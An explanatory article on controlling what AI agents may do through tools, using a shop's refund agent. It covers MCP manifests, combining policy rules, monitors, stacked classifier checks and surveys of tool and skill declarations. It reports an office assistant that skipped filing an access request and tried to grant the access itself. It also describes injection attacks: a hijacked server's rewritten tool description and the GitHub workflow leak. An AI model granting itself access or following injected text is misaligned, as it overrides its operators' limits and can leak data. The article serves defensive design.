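| shell command | prompt | prompt |

The schema in the MCP definition blocks two kinds of bad refund. The definition's annotations only repeat the defaults, so they make no difference to a host that already follows the defaults. The skill doesn't block any bad refunds, and it removes the review in which a person might have noticed that the order was 60 days old. Both manifests include the 30-day rule, but only as text for the model.

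If the shop used both manifests together, the server would still reject the $500 refund, because removing a prompt in the host doesn't affect validation in the server.

### What a list of tool names cannot express

Even if the shop's host blocked every tool not on the skill's list, the agent could make any refund the refund tool can make. How much a listing permits depends on the tool. Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* documents `execute_sql`, a tool for its BigQuery database service, with examples that include deleting rows, dropping a table and dropping a whole dataset. An operator who lists `execute_sql` so that an agent can read sales figures has also permitted all of these, unless the database account behind the tool lacks the rights.

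Some hosts let operators add conditions on arguments. In Claude Code, a deny rule can match an argument's value, either exactly or with a wildcard that stands for any text, so an operator can refuse a particular option. These rules can't compare numbers, so the shop couldn't use one to block amounts over $200. Anthropic doesn't offer the same matching in allow rules, on the grounds that one acceptable argument doesn't mean the whole call is safe.

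A tool's name also doesn't show what its credentials allow. The shop's refund server holds a key to its payment provider. If that key also permits transfers to any bank account, a fault in the server could cost the shop far more than a refund, but the entry `issue_refund` would look the same. According to *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026), MCP also has no field for the sensitivity of the data a server is cleared to handle, so a host can't use one to check whether the server is cleared for the data the agent is about to send.

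MCP's tool descriptions also don't list network destinations. `openWorldHint` is a yes-or-no field for whether a tool interacts with anything external, and the protocol's blog acknowledges that "external" might mean outside the company's network or just outside the machine. The manifests in *AgentBound* do list the addresses a server may contact, and software blocks all others.

The shell is the hardest tool to restrict, because its one name covers every program on the machine. Operators can narrow it with patterns that match the text of a command, but the same program can be started in many ways. Anthropic's example is a rule meant to limit curl, a program for fetching web addresses, to GitHub. The rule fails to match if the command puts an option before the address or uses a different protocol, and a permitted address can redirect elsewhere. Anthropic says a deny rule on shell commands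 covers the form the model usually writes but "isn't a security boundary around the program". An allow rule can approve too much, because if the permitted program can start others, the rule also approves whatever command follows that program's name.

A shell also lets an agent get around limits on other tools. An operator can restrict Claude Code's web-fetching tool to one domain, but an agent with a shell can still use it to reach any address. A rule against writing to a folder covers the built-in file tools and the shell commands Claude Code recognises, but a script the agent runs can still open files there. Anthropic recommends the sandbox for both cases.

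Tool names in MCP should be unique within a server but can repeat across servers, so two servers could both offer `send_email`. The specification recommends that hosts tell such tools apart, for instance by adding a server prefix. It warns against relying on the server's self-reported name for this, because that may not be unique either. Claude Code's rules identify a server by the name the operator gave it in the configuration.

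### Approval covers only the version someone reviewed

A rule that identifies tools by name still applies when the tools behind the name change. In Claude Code, the rule `mcp__github__get_*` pre-approves every tool from the GitHub server whose name begins with "get_". If the server later adds another such tool, the rule pre-approves it too, even though nobody had seen it when the operator wrote the rule.

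MCP allows a server's set of tools to change over time, and the specification only recommends that the server notify hosts. Under the July 2026 revision, a host gets those notices only if it has asked for them. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) also introduces a required field, `ttlMs`, for how long a host may reuse a tool list before fetching it again.

Suppose the email server sets that period to five minutes. The shop's host fetches the list at 10:00, and at 10:02 the developer replaces both the tool's code and its description. Unless a notice arrives, the host may show the model the old description until 10:05, even though every call already runs the new code. The host then fetches the new description, and the protocol lets it put that description into the model's context without asking the shop again. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* concludes more generally that admitting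 a server means admitting every tool it advertises, now and after later changes.

*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes how an attacker could exploit this. A security team audits and approves a server. Weeks later, the attacker takes over the server and rewrites the description of a file-reading tool to include instructions to send data out. MCP has no built-in way for the host to detect the change.

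The catalogue recommends storing a hash of each approved definition. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and in practice any change to the text changes the code. When the shop approves the email tool, its host would compute a hash of the tool's name, description, schema and annotations. The host would recompute the hash whenever it fetched the tool list, and withhold the tool if the hash had changed. It could also withhold any new tool, since that tool would have no stored hash. The check restricts the agent only if the host withholds the tool; if the host just logs the mismatch, the agent can still call it.

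Hashing would catch the rewritten description in that attack, as well as a new argument, a raised refund limit in the schema, or a label switched to read-only. Legitimate edits also change the hash, so the shop would have to review the definition again even if the developer had only corrected a spelling mistake.

A matching hash shows that the definition is the one the shop approved. If the shop missed a hidden instruction when it approved the definition, the hash will still match. The hash also doesn't cover the tool's results, which can contain injected text even when the definition has none.

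Most importantly, the hash doesn't cover the code. The email server's developer could start copying every message to himself without changing the definition. If the server runs on the shop's own machine, the shop can pin it to an audited version, which keeps out later updates. *MCP-38* notes that some servers load code from elsewhere while running, so their behaviour can change even when the installed package doesn't. If the server is remote, the shop has no package to pin. Signatures, which the catalogue also recommends, would let the shop check that a definition came from the developer, but a dishonest developer can sign his own definitions.

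Pinning a manifest is separate from enforcing it. Two research systems, AgentManifest and ToolFence, enforce their manifests, and ToolFence's is also pinned. With an ordinary MCP definition, the email server can contact any address its process can reach, even if the definition's hash matches.

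## How rules from several sources combine into one decision

The shop's rules now come from four sources: head office's limits, the agent's guardrail bundle, the skill's tool list, and the personal settings of the employee running the agent. Several of these can apply to the same call and conflict, so the host needs a procedure to combine them into one decision. Whether a refund goes through can depend on that procedure, even when the rules are the same.

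### A decision function

A decision function takes a proposed call and returns allow, ask or deny. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, describe an open-source host for agents whose decision function has four inputs:

D(tool, arguments, state, policy) → allow, ask or deny

The state is the information the host has at that moment, such as the agent's current mode. The policy is made up of rules. Each rule has an outcome and conditions on the tool's name, the arguments, and the state. A rule matches a call only if all three conditions hold. For example, the rule "deny refunds above $100" matches calls to the refund tool with an amount over 100, in any state, and its outcome is "deny".

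Agentao's rules come in layers, and its algorithm works through them in a fixed order:

1. Deny the call if a built-in check classes it as unsafe.
2. Deny it if the agent is in read-only mode and the tool has no read-only flag.
3. Deny it if any deny rule written for this particular run matches.
4. Go through the host's own rules in order and return the outcome of the first match.
5. Do the same with the rules that belong to the current mode.
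6. If nothing has matched, ask if the tool has a mark requiring confirmation, and otherwise allow the call.

Agentao's planning mode denies file writes. If that ban is one of the mode's rules in step 5, a host rule in step 4 that allows file writes will override it. Only read-only mode has its own check before the host's rules.

Step 6 also means that Agentao doesn't apply default deny to known tools. Jin and colleagues call the procedure conservative because it refuses unknown tools and malformed calls. But if the shop installs a gift-card tool without writing a rule for it or marking it for confirmation, the agent can issue gift cards freely in most modes. Add-ons can tighten a decision by turning an "allow" into an "ask" or refusing the call.

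A decision function can also depend on the model it is supposed to restrain. In one of the paper's examples, the host lets a support agent send a reply if the call's `confidence` argument is at least 0.9. The model fills in the arguments, so a model following an injected instruction could write 0.95. The shop's refund limit doesn't have this weakness, because the rule checks the same amount that the tool pays out.

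Jin and colleagues didn't measure how accurately or how fast Agentao makes these decisions, but they describe the whole procedure, so readers can work out what happens when rules conflict.

### One refund, three rules

Suppose the agent proposes a $150 refund, and three rules match:

- The organisation denies refunds above $100.
- The agent's guardrail bundle asks a person about refunds above $50.
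- The employee running the agent has a setting that allows all refunds.

Under the method called deny wins, one matching deny rule is enough, so the host refuses the refund. With three possible outcomes, the method becomes "the strictest outcome wins". If deny ranks above ask, and ask above allow, the decision is the maximum of the outcomes:

max(deny, ask, allow) = deny

When the strictest matching rule decides, the order of the rules doesn't matter, and adding a deny rule can never let an extra call through. Claude Code works this way in effect, because it checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and stops at the first match.

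Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon, has deny wins built in. The shop could write its limit like this:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource);

forbid (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when { context.amount > 100 };
```

According to Cedar's documentation, Cedar allows a request only if at least one `permit` policy matches and no `forbid` policy does. If no policy matches, Cedar denies the request, so default deny is built into the language.

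Cedar has no "ask" decision. To get one, the shop could define a second action, refunding without approval, and forbid that action above $50. For each refund, the host would first query Cedar about refunding without approval and, if Cedar denied that, about refunding with approval. An $80 refund would fail the first query and pass the second, so the host would ask someone to approve it. A $150 refund would fail both queries.

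Cedar skips any policy it can't evaluate, so errors can undermine a policy. If the host omits the amount, Cedar skips the `forbid` policy above, the `permit` policy still matches, and the refund goes through. ACS instead denies when it hits an error. A shop using Cedar can guard against this by declaring the amount as a required field and having the host validate each request against that declaration.

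#### First match and replacement

Many firewalls use first match, in which the software reads an ordered list and applies the first rule that fits. Under this method, the host refuses the $150 refund if the organisation's rule comes first, asks before paying it if the bundle's does, and pays it without asking if the employee's does.

First match makes exceptions easy to write. If the shop wants to refund more than $100 for a recalled kettle, it can put an allow rule for that kettle above the rule that denies refunds over $100. Under deny wins, the new rule would have no effect, and the shop would have to write the exception into the deny rule. But under first match, a carelessly written allow rule near the top can disable everything below it, and someone reading only the deny rule would not know.

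Open Policy Agent (OPA), a general-purpose policy engine, lets policy authors choose how rules combine. Policies are written in Rego, the language used in Microsoft's email example for ACS. An author can give deny rules precedence by stating that `allow` holds only when no deny rule does, or can let the first matching rule decide by chaining rules with `else`. If two rules give the same variable different values, OPA reports an error. If no rule gives it a value and the author set no default, the result is undefined, and the host has to treat that as a refusal. An operator therefore can't tell how a product resolves conflicts just from knowing that it uses OPA.

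Replacement means discarding one source's policy before evaluating any rules. Foundry, for example, discards a model's guardrail when the agent has its own. If the agent's bundle replaces the organisation's rules, the host asks for approval of the $150 refund. If the employee's settings replace both, the refund goes through. An operator can predict the result by reading only one policy, but head office can't use replacement alone to set a limit that holds for every agent.

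### Intersection with the user's authority

The employee's setting allows all refunds, but the employee may not be entitled to make all refunds. Intersection deals with this by treating each source as a set of permitted calls. The agent may make a call only if the call is in every set:

agent's authority = what the task needs ∩ what the organisation permits ∩ what the user may do

If the $100 limit applies to employees as well as agents, the $150 refund is outside two of these sets, and the employee's setting can't allow it. Even for a refund inside all three sets, the host still needs a rule about prompts, such as the one in the bundle.

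Intersection and deny-wins give the same answer in this case, but they differ on calls that one source doesn't mention. Suppose the organisation permits gift cards and the employee may issue them, but they aren't part of the agent's task. Under Cedar's rule, the organisation's `permit` is enough to let the agent issue them if nobody has forbidden it. Under intersection, the agent can't issue them, because the task's set doesn't include them.

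The table compares the methods on the $150 refund and on one of $80, assuming that the $100 limit binds the employee:

| Method | $80 refund | $150 refund |
|---|---|---|
| Deny wins | asks | refuses |
| First match, organisation's rule at the top, bundle's next | asks | refuses |
| First match, bundle's rule at the top | asks | asks |
| First match, employee's rule at the top | pays | pays |
| Replacement by the bundle | asks | asks |
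| Replacement by the employee's settings | pays | pays |
| Intersection, with the bundle's prompt | asks | refuses |

If head office wants its limit to hold, it needs deny wins, intersection, or a first-match list whose top entries only it can edit.

#### Microsoft's Dynamic Permissions

In October 2026 Microsoft announced Dynamic Permissions, a feature for its identity service Entra that is built on intersection. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions when they stray* reports that an agent receives only the authority an approved task needs, for as long as the task needs it. Organisation-wide policies keep the agent from obtaining authority its user lacks. Employees keep their own access, and higher-impact actions can require human approval. According to Clubic's *Pour limiter les dérapages, Microsoft veut surveiller les agents IA en continu*, the agent starts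 with no standing permissions.

The preview that followed in November looks narrower than the announcement. *How Microsoft Entra Dynamic Permissions preview works* (Bradley, 2026) describes an administrator's page for finding and removing excessive permissions in supported applications. In Bradley's first tests, many resource types were unsupported, and some applications returned "Unable to check". He adds that the page alone doesn't demonstrate the whole process Microsoft described, in which an agent's authority grows and shrinks with its task.

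The preview also has separation-of-duties rules, which bar one identity from holding two named roles. Bradley gives the example of an agent that may create invoices or approve payments but not both. The shop could likewise have one agent assess refund claims and another pay them. An attacker would then have to mislead both agents, although that may not be hard if the second trusts whatever the first writes.

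#### Where the user's authority is the wrong limit

When an agent acts on a user's behalf, it makes sense to allow only actions that both the agent's permissions and the user's permit. In an example from Microsoft's documentation for agent identities, an agent with delegated permission to read a user's mailbox can access only that user's data. An administrator can also explicitly grant an agent broader access.

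The shop's customers have no authority to issue refunds, so if the host intersected the agent's authority with a customer's, the agent could never issue one. The agent has to act on the shop's authority when it issues refunds. The shop can still use intersection for look-ups, so that the agent can see only the orders of the customer it is talking to.

Even when the agent does act for the user, the user may have far more authority than the task needs. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test of an office assistant built to file requests for access. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. The assistant skipped the request and tried to grant the access itself. If the user had been an administrator who could grant access, a limit based only on the user's authority would have allowed this,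 and a limit based on the task would have been needed to stop it.

Prompt injection exploits the same excess. Security specialists call a trusted program a confused deputy when someone steers it into using its privileges for the wrong party. Intersection stops employees from using the agent to get around their own limits, but an outsider's text can still steer the agent into misusing powers that the employee has.

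### Limits that need a memory

Suppose the agent proposes three refunds of $50 for the same order. The rules for refunds above $50 and above $100 don't apply to any of them, so only the employee's allow rule matches, and every method in the table allows all three. The customer receives $150, which the organisation would have refused as a single payment.

To prevent this, the rule has to use the state. The host can keep a running total for each order and deny any refund that would take the total above $100:

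| Refund | Total before | Total if paid | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| first $50 | $0 | $50 | pay |
| second $50 | $50 | $100 | pay |
| third $50 | $100 | $150 | deny |

The shop has to choose what the total covers. A total for each conversation resets to zero when the customer opens a new chat, and a total for each order misses a customer who spreads claims over ten orders. With ACS, the host would also have to store the total and include the current figure in every snapshot.

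Even a correctly calculated total can fail to enforce a limit if the host updates it too late. A model can propose several calls in one turn. In Agentao's published algorithm, the host decides on all of them, then runs the approved ones, and only then updates the state. If the model proposes the three refunds together, a rule that reads the total from the state will read $0 each time and approve all three. To avoid this, the host could reserve each amount when it approves the call and release it if the refund fails.

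A system can also grant permission for one specific action, to be used only once. In the Biometric Update column's design, an employee asks for access to a dashboard and confirms exactly what the agent will submit. The system records the agent, the employee's account, the dashboard and the permitted action, and the permission expires if the agent doesn't use it. The receiving system checks the submission against this record and accepts it once. If the reply gets lost and the agent resends the identical request, the system returns the original tracking number and doesn't create a second request. The shop could issue this kind of permission for a single $50 refund, and the second and third refunds would each need a new confirmation.

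### Permitted calls that do harm together

A running total works when the calls are of the same kind and the harm adds up, but harm can also come from combining different calls. Suppose the agent is allowed to read the shop's supplier contracts, because customers ask when goods will be back in stock, and is also allowed to send email. If it reads a contract and then emails the contents to a stranger, the shop has leaked a confidential document through two permitted calls.

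ITPro's *AI agents are gaining employee-level access. How partners can stop over-privileged automation* mentions a demonstration in which security researchers manipulated GitHub Agentic Workflows, which run agents on software projects, into retrieving information from private repositories and publishing it in public comments. The agent had access to both text from outsiders and the private material.

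The simplest defence is for the host to record, in one bit of memory, whether the agent has read a private file during this run. Once the agent has read one, the host denies email to outside addresses. This would stop the leak, but if the agent had looked in a contract to find out when a customer's kettle would be back in stock, it would also stop the agent from emailing her that it will be Friday.

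Information-flow tracking tries to be more precise by labeling data instead of the whole run. The contract is labeled "private", anything derived from it inherits the label, and the host denies an outside email only if its contents have that label. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* takes this approach. PACE, ToolFence and ToolGuardian are other research systems that track sequences of calls or the sources of their arguments.

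Tracking is difficult because the model reads the customer's message, the order and the contract together, and software outside the model can't easily determine which of them shaped a given sentence. A cautious tracker would label everything the model writes after reading the contract as private, which amounts to the one-bit rule again. A more lenient tracker could check the email for text copied from the contract, but rewording can defeat it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, acknowledge that their own search for protected values misses paraphrase, translation and text broken into fragments.

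Microsoft has announced a different use of state, in which signs of risk reduce an agent's permissions during a run. Help Net Security describes an agent that processes expense claims, encounters suspicious instructions and then attempts something unrelated. The system could revoke its permission to approve expenses but still let it review them. This avoids restricting every agent that reads a private file, but it works only if the system detects the suspicious behaviour before the data has left.

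### Which policies a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the computer scientist Fred Schneider worked out which policies a run-time monitor can enforce. His monitor watches a program step by step and halts it if the next step would break the policy. He describes such monitors as automata, machines that move between states as they read each step. One of his examples is a policy against sending messages after reading a file. The automaton for it has two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and the program can't send messages in the second state, like the one-bit rule above.

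Schneider proved that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties. A safety property meets two conditions:

- It judges each run by itself, without reference to other possible runs.
- Any run that violates it does so at a definite point, after which no continuation can repair the violation.

The running total for refunds meets both conditions. Once a payment takes the total over $100, the agent has violated the limit, and nothing it does later can undo that.

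The rule "Every customer with a valid claim eventually gets a refund" fails the second condition because the monitor can never establish a violation. However long a customer has waited, the refund might still come. Adding a deadline would let the monitor establish a violation once the deadline passes, but halting the agent then wouldn't refund the customer.

The policy "The agent's emails reveal nothing about the supplier contracts" fails the first condition. Testing it requires comparing at least two runs, to see whether the emails would have been the same if the contracts had been different, but the monitor has access to only one. Information-flow tracking instead enforces a substitute that it can check within a single run, such as "no email carries the private label". If the labels are cautious enough, enforcing the substitute also enforces the original policy, but it also blocks some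 harmless emails.

Schneider's result rests on assumptions about the monitor:

- It sees every relevant step before the step takes effect.
- It can stop the program.
- The program can't tamper with it.
- It knows only the steps so far, and hasn't analysed the program to predict what it might do.

The result shows that a monitor can enforce only safety properties, but it doesn't guarantee that a monitor can enforce all of them, since some steps may be beyond the monitor's control.

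The first assumption often fails in agent hosts. If the shop used the tool guardrails in OpenAI's Agents SDK to enforce "no sending after reading", the agent could still read the contract with a function tool and send it with the built-in shell, because those guardrails don't apply to shell calls.

Besides halting the agent, hosts can refuse one call and let the run continue, or alter the call's arguments, as ACS does with its "transform" verdict. Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker later studied monitors that can suppress or insert actions, and showed that they can enforce some policies that are not safety properties. For example, a monitor could hold back a payment until the agent has recorded the reason for it, and then release both. The problem of comparing two runs remains, even when the monitor is a language model.

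### The arithmetic of stacked checks

Schneider's monitor applies its policy without mistakes, but classifiers make errors, so operators often stack several in the hope that one will catch what another misses. Under a deny-wins rule, a false positive from any one of them can stop a legitimate run.

Suppose the shop puts four checks on every tool call, each of which wrongly blocks 2% of legitimate calls, and a complicated case takes 20 calls. That makes 80 chances for a false alarm. If the errors are independent and any alarm stops the run, the probability that a legitimate run gets stopped is

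1 − 0.98⁸⁰ ≈ 0.80

Four out of five legitimate 20-call runs would fail, even though each check allows 98% of legitimate calls. A kettle refund with three tool calls would fail about 22% of the time. Keeping failures below 5% in 20-call runs would require each check to wrongly block no more than about one in 1,560 legitimate calls.

The checks' errors are unlikely to be fully independent, and any overlap can change the failure rate a lot. If the four checks always misfire on the same calls, they act as one check, and about 33% of the 20-call runs fail. If they misfire on every call in the same *runs*, perhaps because of how certain customers write, only 2% of runs fail, but those customers never get served. A faulty coded rule is an extreme case, since it refuses the same valid claims every time.

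The case for stacking rests on misses, where a check lets a harmful call through. If each of the four checks misses 10% of attacks and the misses are independent, all four miss an attack with probability

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

or one attack in 10,000. This multiplication is valid only under the same assumption of independence. If the checks all miss the same attacks, four of them still let through 10%.

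A small overlap in what the checks miss can make the calculation badly wrong. Suppose none of the checks can recognise 5% of attacks, perhaps because those attacks are in a language that none of the classifiers was trained on. Suppose also that each check misses 10% of attacks overall, and that the checks' misses on the other 95% of attacks are independent. The stack then misses just over 5% of attacks, about 500 times the rate obtained by multiplying the four miss rates. Each check would still show a 10% miss rate when tested separately, so the shop would have to test all four on the same attacks to find the overlap.

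Checks seem likely to miss the same attacks when they use the same underlying model or learned from similar examples. An attacker who can try many versions of a message will also keep the ones that get past every check, and the miss rate for those may be much higher than for a fixed set of test attacks.

The operator can reduce false alarms by requiring two of the four checks to agree before the host blocks a call. If the checks' errors are independent, the share of legitimate 20-call runs that fail drops from 80% to about 4.6%. The share of attacks that get through rises from 0.01% to 0.37%, because an attack now succeeds when any three checks miss it. If each alarm instead asked a person to approve the call, legitimate runs would continue, but with 80 checks at 2% each, that person would have to answer an average of 1.6 needless prompts per run.

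## How often published tools and skills declare their powers, and how accurately

Operators often choose a component by reading its manifest. The shop could read the email server's descriptions and annotations before installing it, but they would help only if the developer had filled them in and they matched the code. Several research teams have counted how often developers fill in these fields across thousands of published tools and skills. Accuracy is harder to measure because someone must also work out what each component can do.

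### Annotations on MCP tools

Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, made the largest count, using the official MCP registry as of 27 July 2026. The registry listed 18,688 distinct servers. They excluded the 9,454 that had no remote address, because examining those would have meant running the servers' code themselves. They requested tool lists from the other 9,234, and 4,838 returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291 tools. They did not call any of these tools.

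Of these tools, 74% had at least one of the four annotations. But a single publisher supplied 45% of all the tools, and every one of its tools had all four. The figures look quite different without it:

| Share of tools with | All publishers | Without the largest |
|---|---|---|
| at least one annotation | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| all four annotations | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| the largest publisher's usual combination | 39.9% | 7.3% |
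| a `destructiveHint` that applies | 12.9% | 11.7% |
| a label marking the tool as destructive | 3.1% | 3.2% |

The publisher's usual combination of hints is read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world, which Trofimov and Novikov call its template. A `destructiveHint` applies only to tools that aren't marked read-only. Most tools that have one are marked read-only, so it adds nothing to them.

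Labels like these could remove many prompts. If a host trusted every label and asked a person only about tools that might destroy data, it would skip the prompt for tools marked read-only or non-destructive. These make up at least 62% of the tools in the census, or 34% without the largest publisher. Nobody knows how many of them are actually non-destructive, because the census recorded what servers declare and didn't test how their tools behave.

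*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* covers 1,856 tools from 100 servers, which were chosen by searching GitHub, ranking the results by stars and screening them by hand. All but 325 of the tools, about 82%, had no annotations, compared with 26% in the census, or 47% without the largest publisher. The paper's sample consists of popular open-source projects, while the census covers remote servers that anyone can register. Tool authors may also have started using annotations more during 2026.

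The smaller study also graded the tools' descriptions. About 65% explained just the tool's basic function, and only 7% included any security restriction, guidance against misuse or limit on access, so operators usually can't learn from a description what a tool must not do.

### Whether MCP descriptions match the code

*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the descriptions of 19,200 tools on 2,214 servers with the tools' code. The study's program collects the code behind each tool and prompts a language model to check whether the description matches it. A second prompt tells the model to look for mismatches, because a model's answer tends to follow whatever the question suggests. If the two answers conflict, the program uses a third prompt to decide between them. This method flagged 9.93% of the tools as having descriptions that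 didn't match their code, and a small fraction of the servers accounted for most of these tools.

In most of these mismatches, the description includes something the code doesn't do, such as searching cloud storage as well as local files. That may waste a call, but it doesn't give the agent a power the operator had overlooked. Undeclared side effects are more serious. In one example from Shi and colleagues, a tool described as a weather look-up also saves the city, updates the user's profile and sends the query to an analytics service.

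Limits can also fail when a tool's description gives the wrong meaning for an argument. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, examined 10,831 MCP servers and found wrong parameter meanings on 3,449 of them. Suppose the shop's refund tool describes its amount as cents, but the code treats it as dollars. To limit refunds to $100, the shop writes a rule that denies amounts above 10,000. The model enters 5,000 for a $50 refund, the rule allows it, and the customer receives $5,000.

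Neither study measured how accurate annotations are. Shi and colleagues compared the code with each tool's name, description and input schema, so their 9.93% is not an error rate for labels such as `readOnlyHint`. Programs that survey source code also miss tools. *When Neither Side Confirms* reports a manual check of 40 repositories that found 319 destructive tools. The study's program had located 188 of them and recognised only 54 as destructive.

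### Tool lists in skill headers

Skill authors declare tools less often than MCP authors annotate them. For *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) scanned 6,309 listings from two skill marketplaces, skillsmp and ClawHub, in July and August 2026. Of the 6,061 with a readable header, 770 (about 13%) listed tools under `allowed-tools`.

A tool list can also spread when other projects copy the skill. Gao, Baltes and colleagues (2026), in *From Registry to Repository*, collected 18,463 skills from the registry skills.sh and 23,199 from software projects on GitHub. They found that projects that copy a skill from the registry usually keep the text almost word for word, and that 53% of reused skills never change after adoption. So if the original skill pre-approves use of the shell, its copies probably do too.

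The field only pre-approves tools, so leaving it empty does no harm on a host that normally asks for approval before a tool call, though it gives a reviewer nothing to check. A library that often fills in the field may put its users at more risk. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) describes a library of 163 skills for researchers, of which 100 fill in the field and 94 request shell access. The effect of these requests depends on the host. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), Claude Code applies the field when it authorises tool use, but Anthropic's Agent SDK doesn't read it.

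To check the 770 declarations, Pandey and colleagues had a language model read each skill's whole bundle, including its scripts, and infer what the skill could do. They then compared these inferences with the skill's header for five kinds of power, such as running shell commands, reading files and reaching the network. They left out access to passwords and environment settings because the header has no term for either.

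| Header compared with the bundle | Listings | Effect on a host that honours the field |
|---|---|---|
| matches | 166 | removes prompts only for powers the skill has |
| only omits powers | 300 | leaves the prompts for what it omits |
| only lists surplus powers | 147 | removes prompts for tools the skill doesn't need |
| omits some and lists surplus ones | 157 | does both |

In total across the rows, 457 headers (59%) understate what the skill can do and 304 (39%) overstate it. Authors most often leave out shell commands and network access, and most often add file reading that the bundle doesn't need.

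Among listings that filled in the field, 88% on ClawHub omitted something, compared with 31% on skillsmp. ClawHub authors also filled in the field more often, in 18% of readable listings compared with 10% on skillsmp. Higher use of the field therefore doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers can rely on it.

A header that understates a skill's powers may lead a reviewer to think the skill is safer than it is, but only a header that overstates them changes what the agent can do without approval.

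### How far to trust the skill figures

Calling an omission an "understatement" assumes that the header is a full inventory, which the specification doesn't require. A careful author might list only the order look-up so that the host keeps asking before refunds and shell commands. The comparison would count that header as understated, even though the shop should prefer it. The 59% therefore shows that reviewers can't use the field as an inventory, but it is weak evidence of how many authors made a mistake.

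The comparison also depends on how the model read each bundle. Pandey and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 for most listings and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the rest. When they rescanned 89 listings, the verdict on whether a skill was malicious stayed the same for 84% of them. People also read 140 apparently benign skills in full and found no missed threat. Both checks concerned malice, however, and the paper reports no human check of whether the model correctly identified a skill's powers.

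Metano Labs built and runs the scanner, and the scoring rubric and prompts are proprietary, so outsiders can't easily repeat the work. Three of the five authors work at Metano. The authors disclose this conflict of interest and acknowledge that no third party has evaluated the scanner. The 59% figure depends on the scanner's inferences about what each bundle could do, but the finding that few skills declare tools only requires reading the headers.

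The sample was not random either. The researchers drew listings from bands of popularity, measured by stars on skillsmp and downloads on ClawHub, and left out the most popular skills and those nobody used. One publisher supplied 266 of the listings. When the team added 1,500 ClawHub listings, the share with signs of malicious intent fell from 6.3% to 3.6%. The gap between 88% and 31% might also change with a larger sample, although only a very large shift would close it.

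Finally, the model found evidence that half of the 6,309 skills could run shell commands. But when the researchers ran the skills in a sandbox, they recorded shell commands from only 518 of them, about one in twelve.

The first figure may overstate the danger in ordinary use, but the second isn't a reliable measure of it. Most skills ran only once, on one task, so much of their code never executed. Some bundles contained a set-up script that no other file in the skill mentioned, and the sandbox run never executed it. On the other hand, a recorded command may have come from the test agent rather than the skill. A smaller group of skills also had control runs, and shell commands appeared in all of them.

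The sandbox runs give some support to the header comparison. Among the 770 skills that made declarations, the researchers recorded 91 using at least one of the five powers, and 54 of those used one that the header had omitted. These runs have the same attribution problem, so they don't establish how often headers omit a power.

When the shop limits what a skill can do, the skill's potential power matters more than its observed behaviour, because a skill that runs no shell commands in testing may still run one after a customer's message contains an injected instruction. Observed behaviour matters more when the shop estimates how often something will go wrong.

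### Why phone apps asked for too much

Researchers who made the same comparison for Android apps found that developers tended to make the opposite error, requesting more permissions than their apps needed. Later studies found the same in browser extensions and in skills for Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. Pandey and colleagues attribute the difference to enforcement. Those systems blocked anything a developer had not requested, while an agent skill can use tools that its header omits.

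The permission errors left in published phone apps are mostly surplus requests, because enforcement exposes missing permissions during testing but not unneeded ones. If a developer forgets to request the camera for an app that scans receipts, the scan fails the first time he tests it, so he adds the permission. If he also requests the user's location, which the app never uses, nothing fails and he has no reason to notice.

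A skill's author gets no such warning. If the header omits the shell, the agent can still run shell commands, perhaps after a prompt, and the skill works. Extra entries don't cause failures either, which fits the finding that 39% of skills with declarations list more than they need. The lack of enforcement seems to have let omissions survive without making authors more careful about asking for too much.

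This explanation is plausible, but Pandey and colleagues didn't test it. It also can't account for the gap between the marketplaces, because neither one enforces the field. Part of the gap might exist because ClawHub's skills tend to do more, so their authors have more to leave out. The scanner found notable exposure in 66% of ClawHub's skills, compared with 39% of those on skillsmp.

If a host enforced the existing field as an upper limit, the 5,291 readable listings that name no tools would lose access to all of them, and the 457 that understate their powers would lose access to some. Their authors would then have a reason to complete the lists, but judging by Android phones, some would ask for more than they needed. The shop would have an enforced limit but would still need to check whether it was too high.

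### Powers that go beyond the user's request

An accurate header can still permit too much for a particular job. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore ignores the tool list and compares a skill's actions with what the user asked for. In one example, a published skill tracks periods of focused work and graphs them. A user who asks for last week's graph needs the skill to read some local records, but its instructions also tell the agent to send the report to an outside recipient on Telegram and to collect the computer's identifiers and command history.

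Wu and colleagues base their definition on the principle of least privilege, applied to one request at a time:

over-privileged = sensitive and (unauthorised or unnecessary)

An action is sensitive if it is one of several types, such as reading private data, sending data out or running commands. It is unauthorised if the request doesn't cover its operation, data, destination or side effects. It is unnecessary if the agent could skip it and still do the core of the task and give the user what they asked for. For example, sending the report to Telegram is over-privileged when the user only wants to see the graph. If the user asks the agent to send the graph to that Telegram recipient, the same action is authorised and necessary.

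SkillScope applies the definition in four steps:

1. It maps the actions in the skill's instructions and scripts, and a language model picks out those that may exceed the skill's stated purpose.
2. It generates user requests that should lead the agent to each of those actions, along with any test files the agent needs.
3. It runs the skill twice on each request in a sandbox, once as published and once with the suspect action removed or disabled.
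4. A model judges whether the request authorised the action and whether the second run still completed the task.

The researchers collected 110,046 skills, mainly from the same two marketplaces that Pandey and colleagues used, and kept 68,312 after removing duplicates and unavailable bundles. The first step found suspect actions in 8,328 skills, and the later steps confirmed over-privilege in 6,590, just under 10% of the 68,312. In 5,541 of these, the plain-language instructions were at least partly responsible, so a scanner that read only the scripts would have missed most cases.

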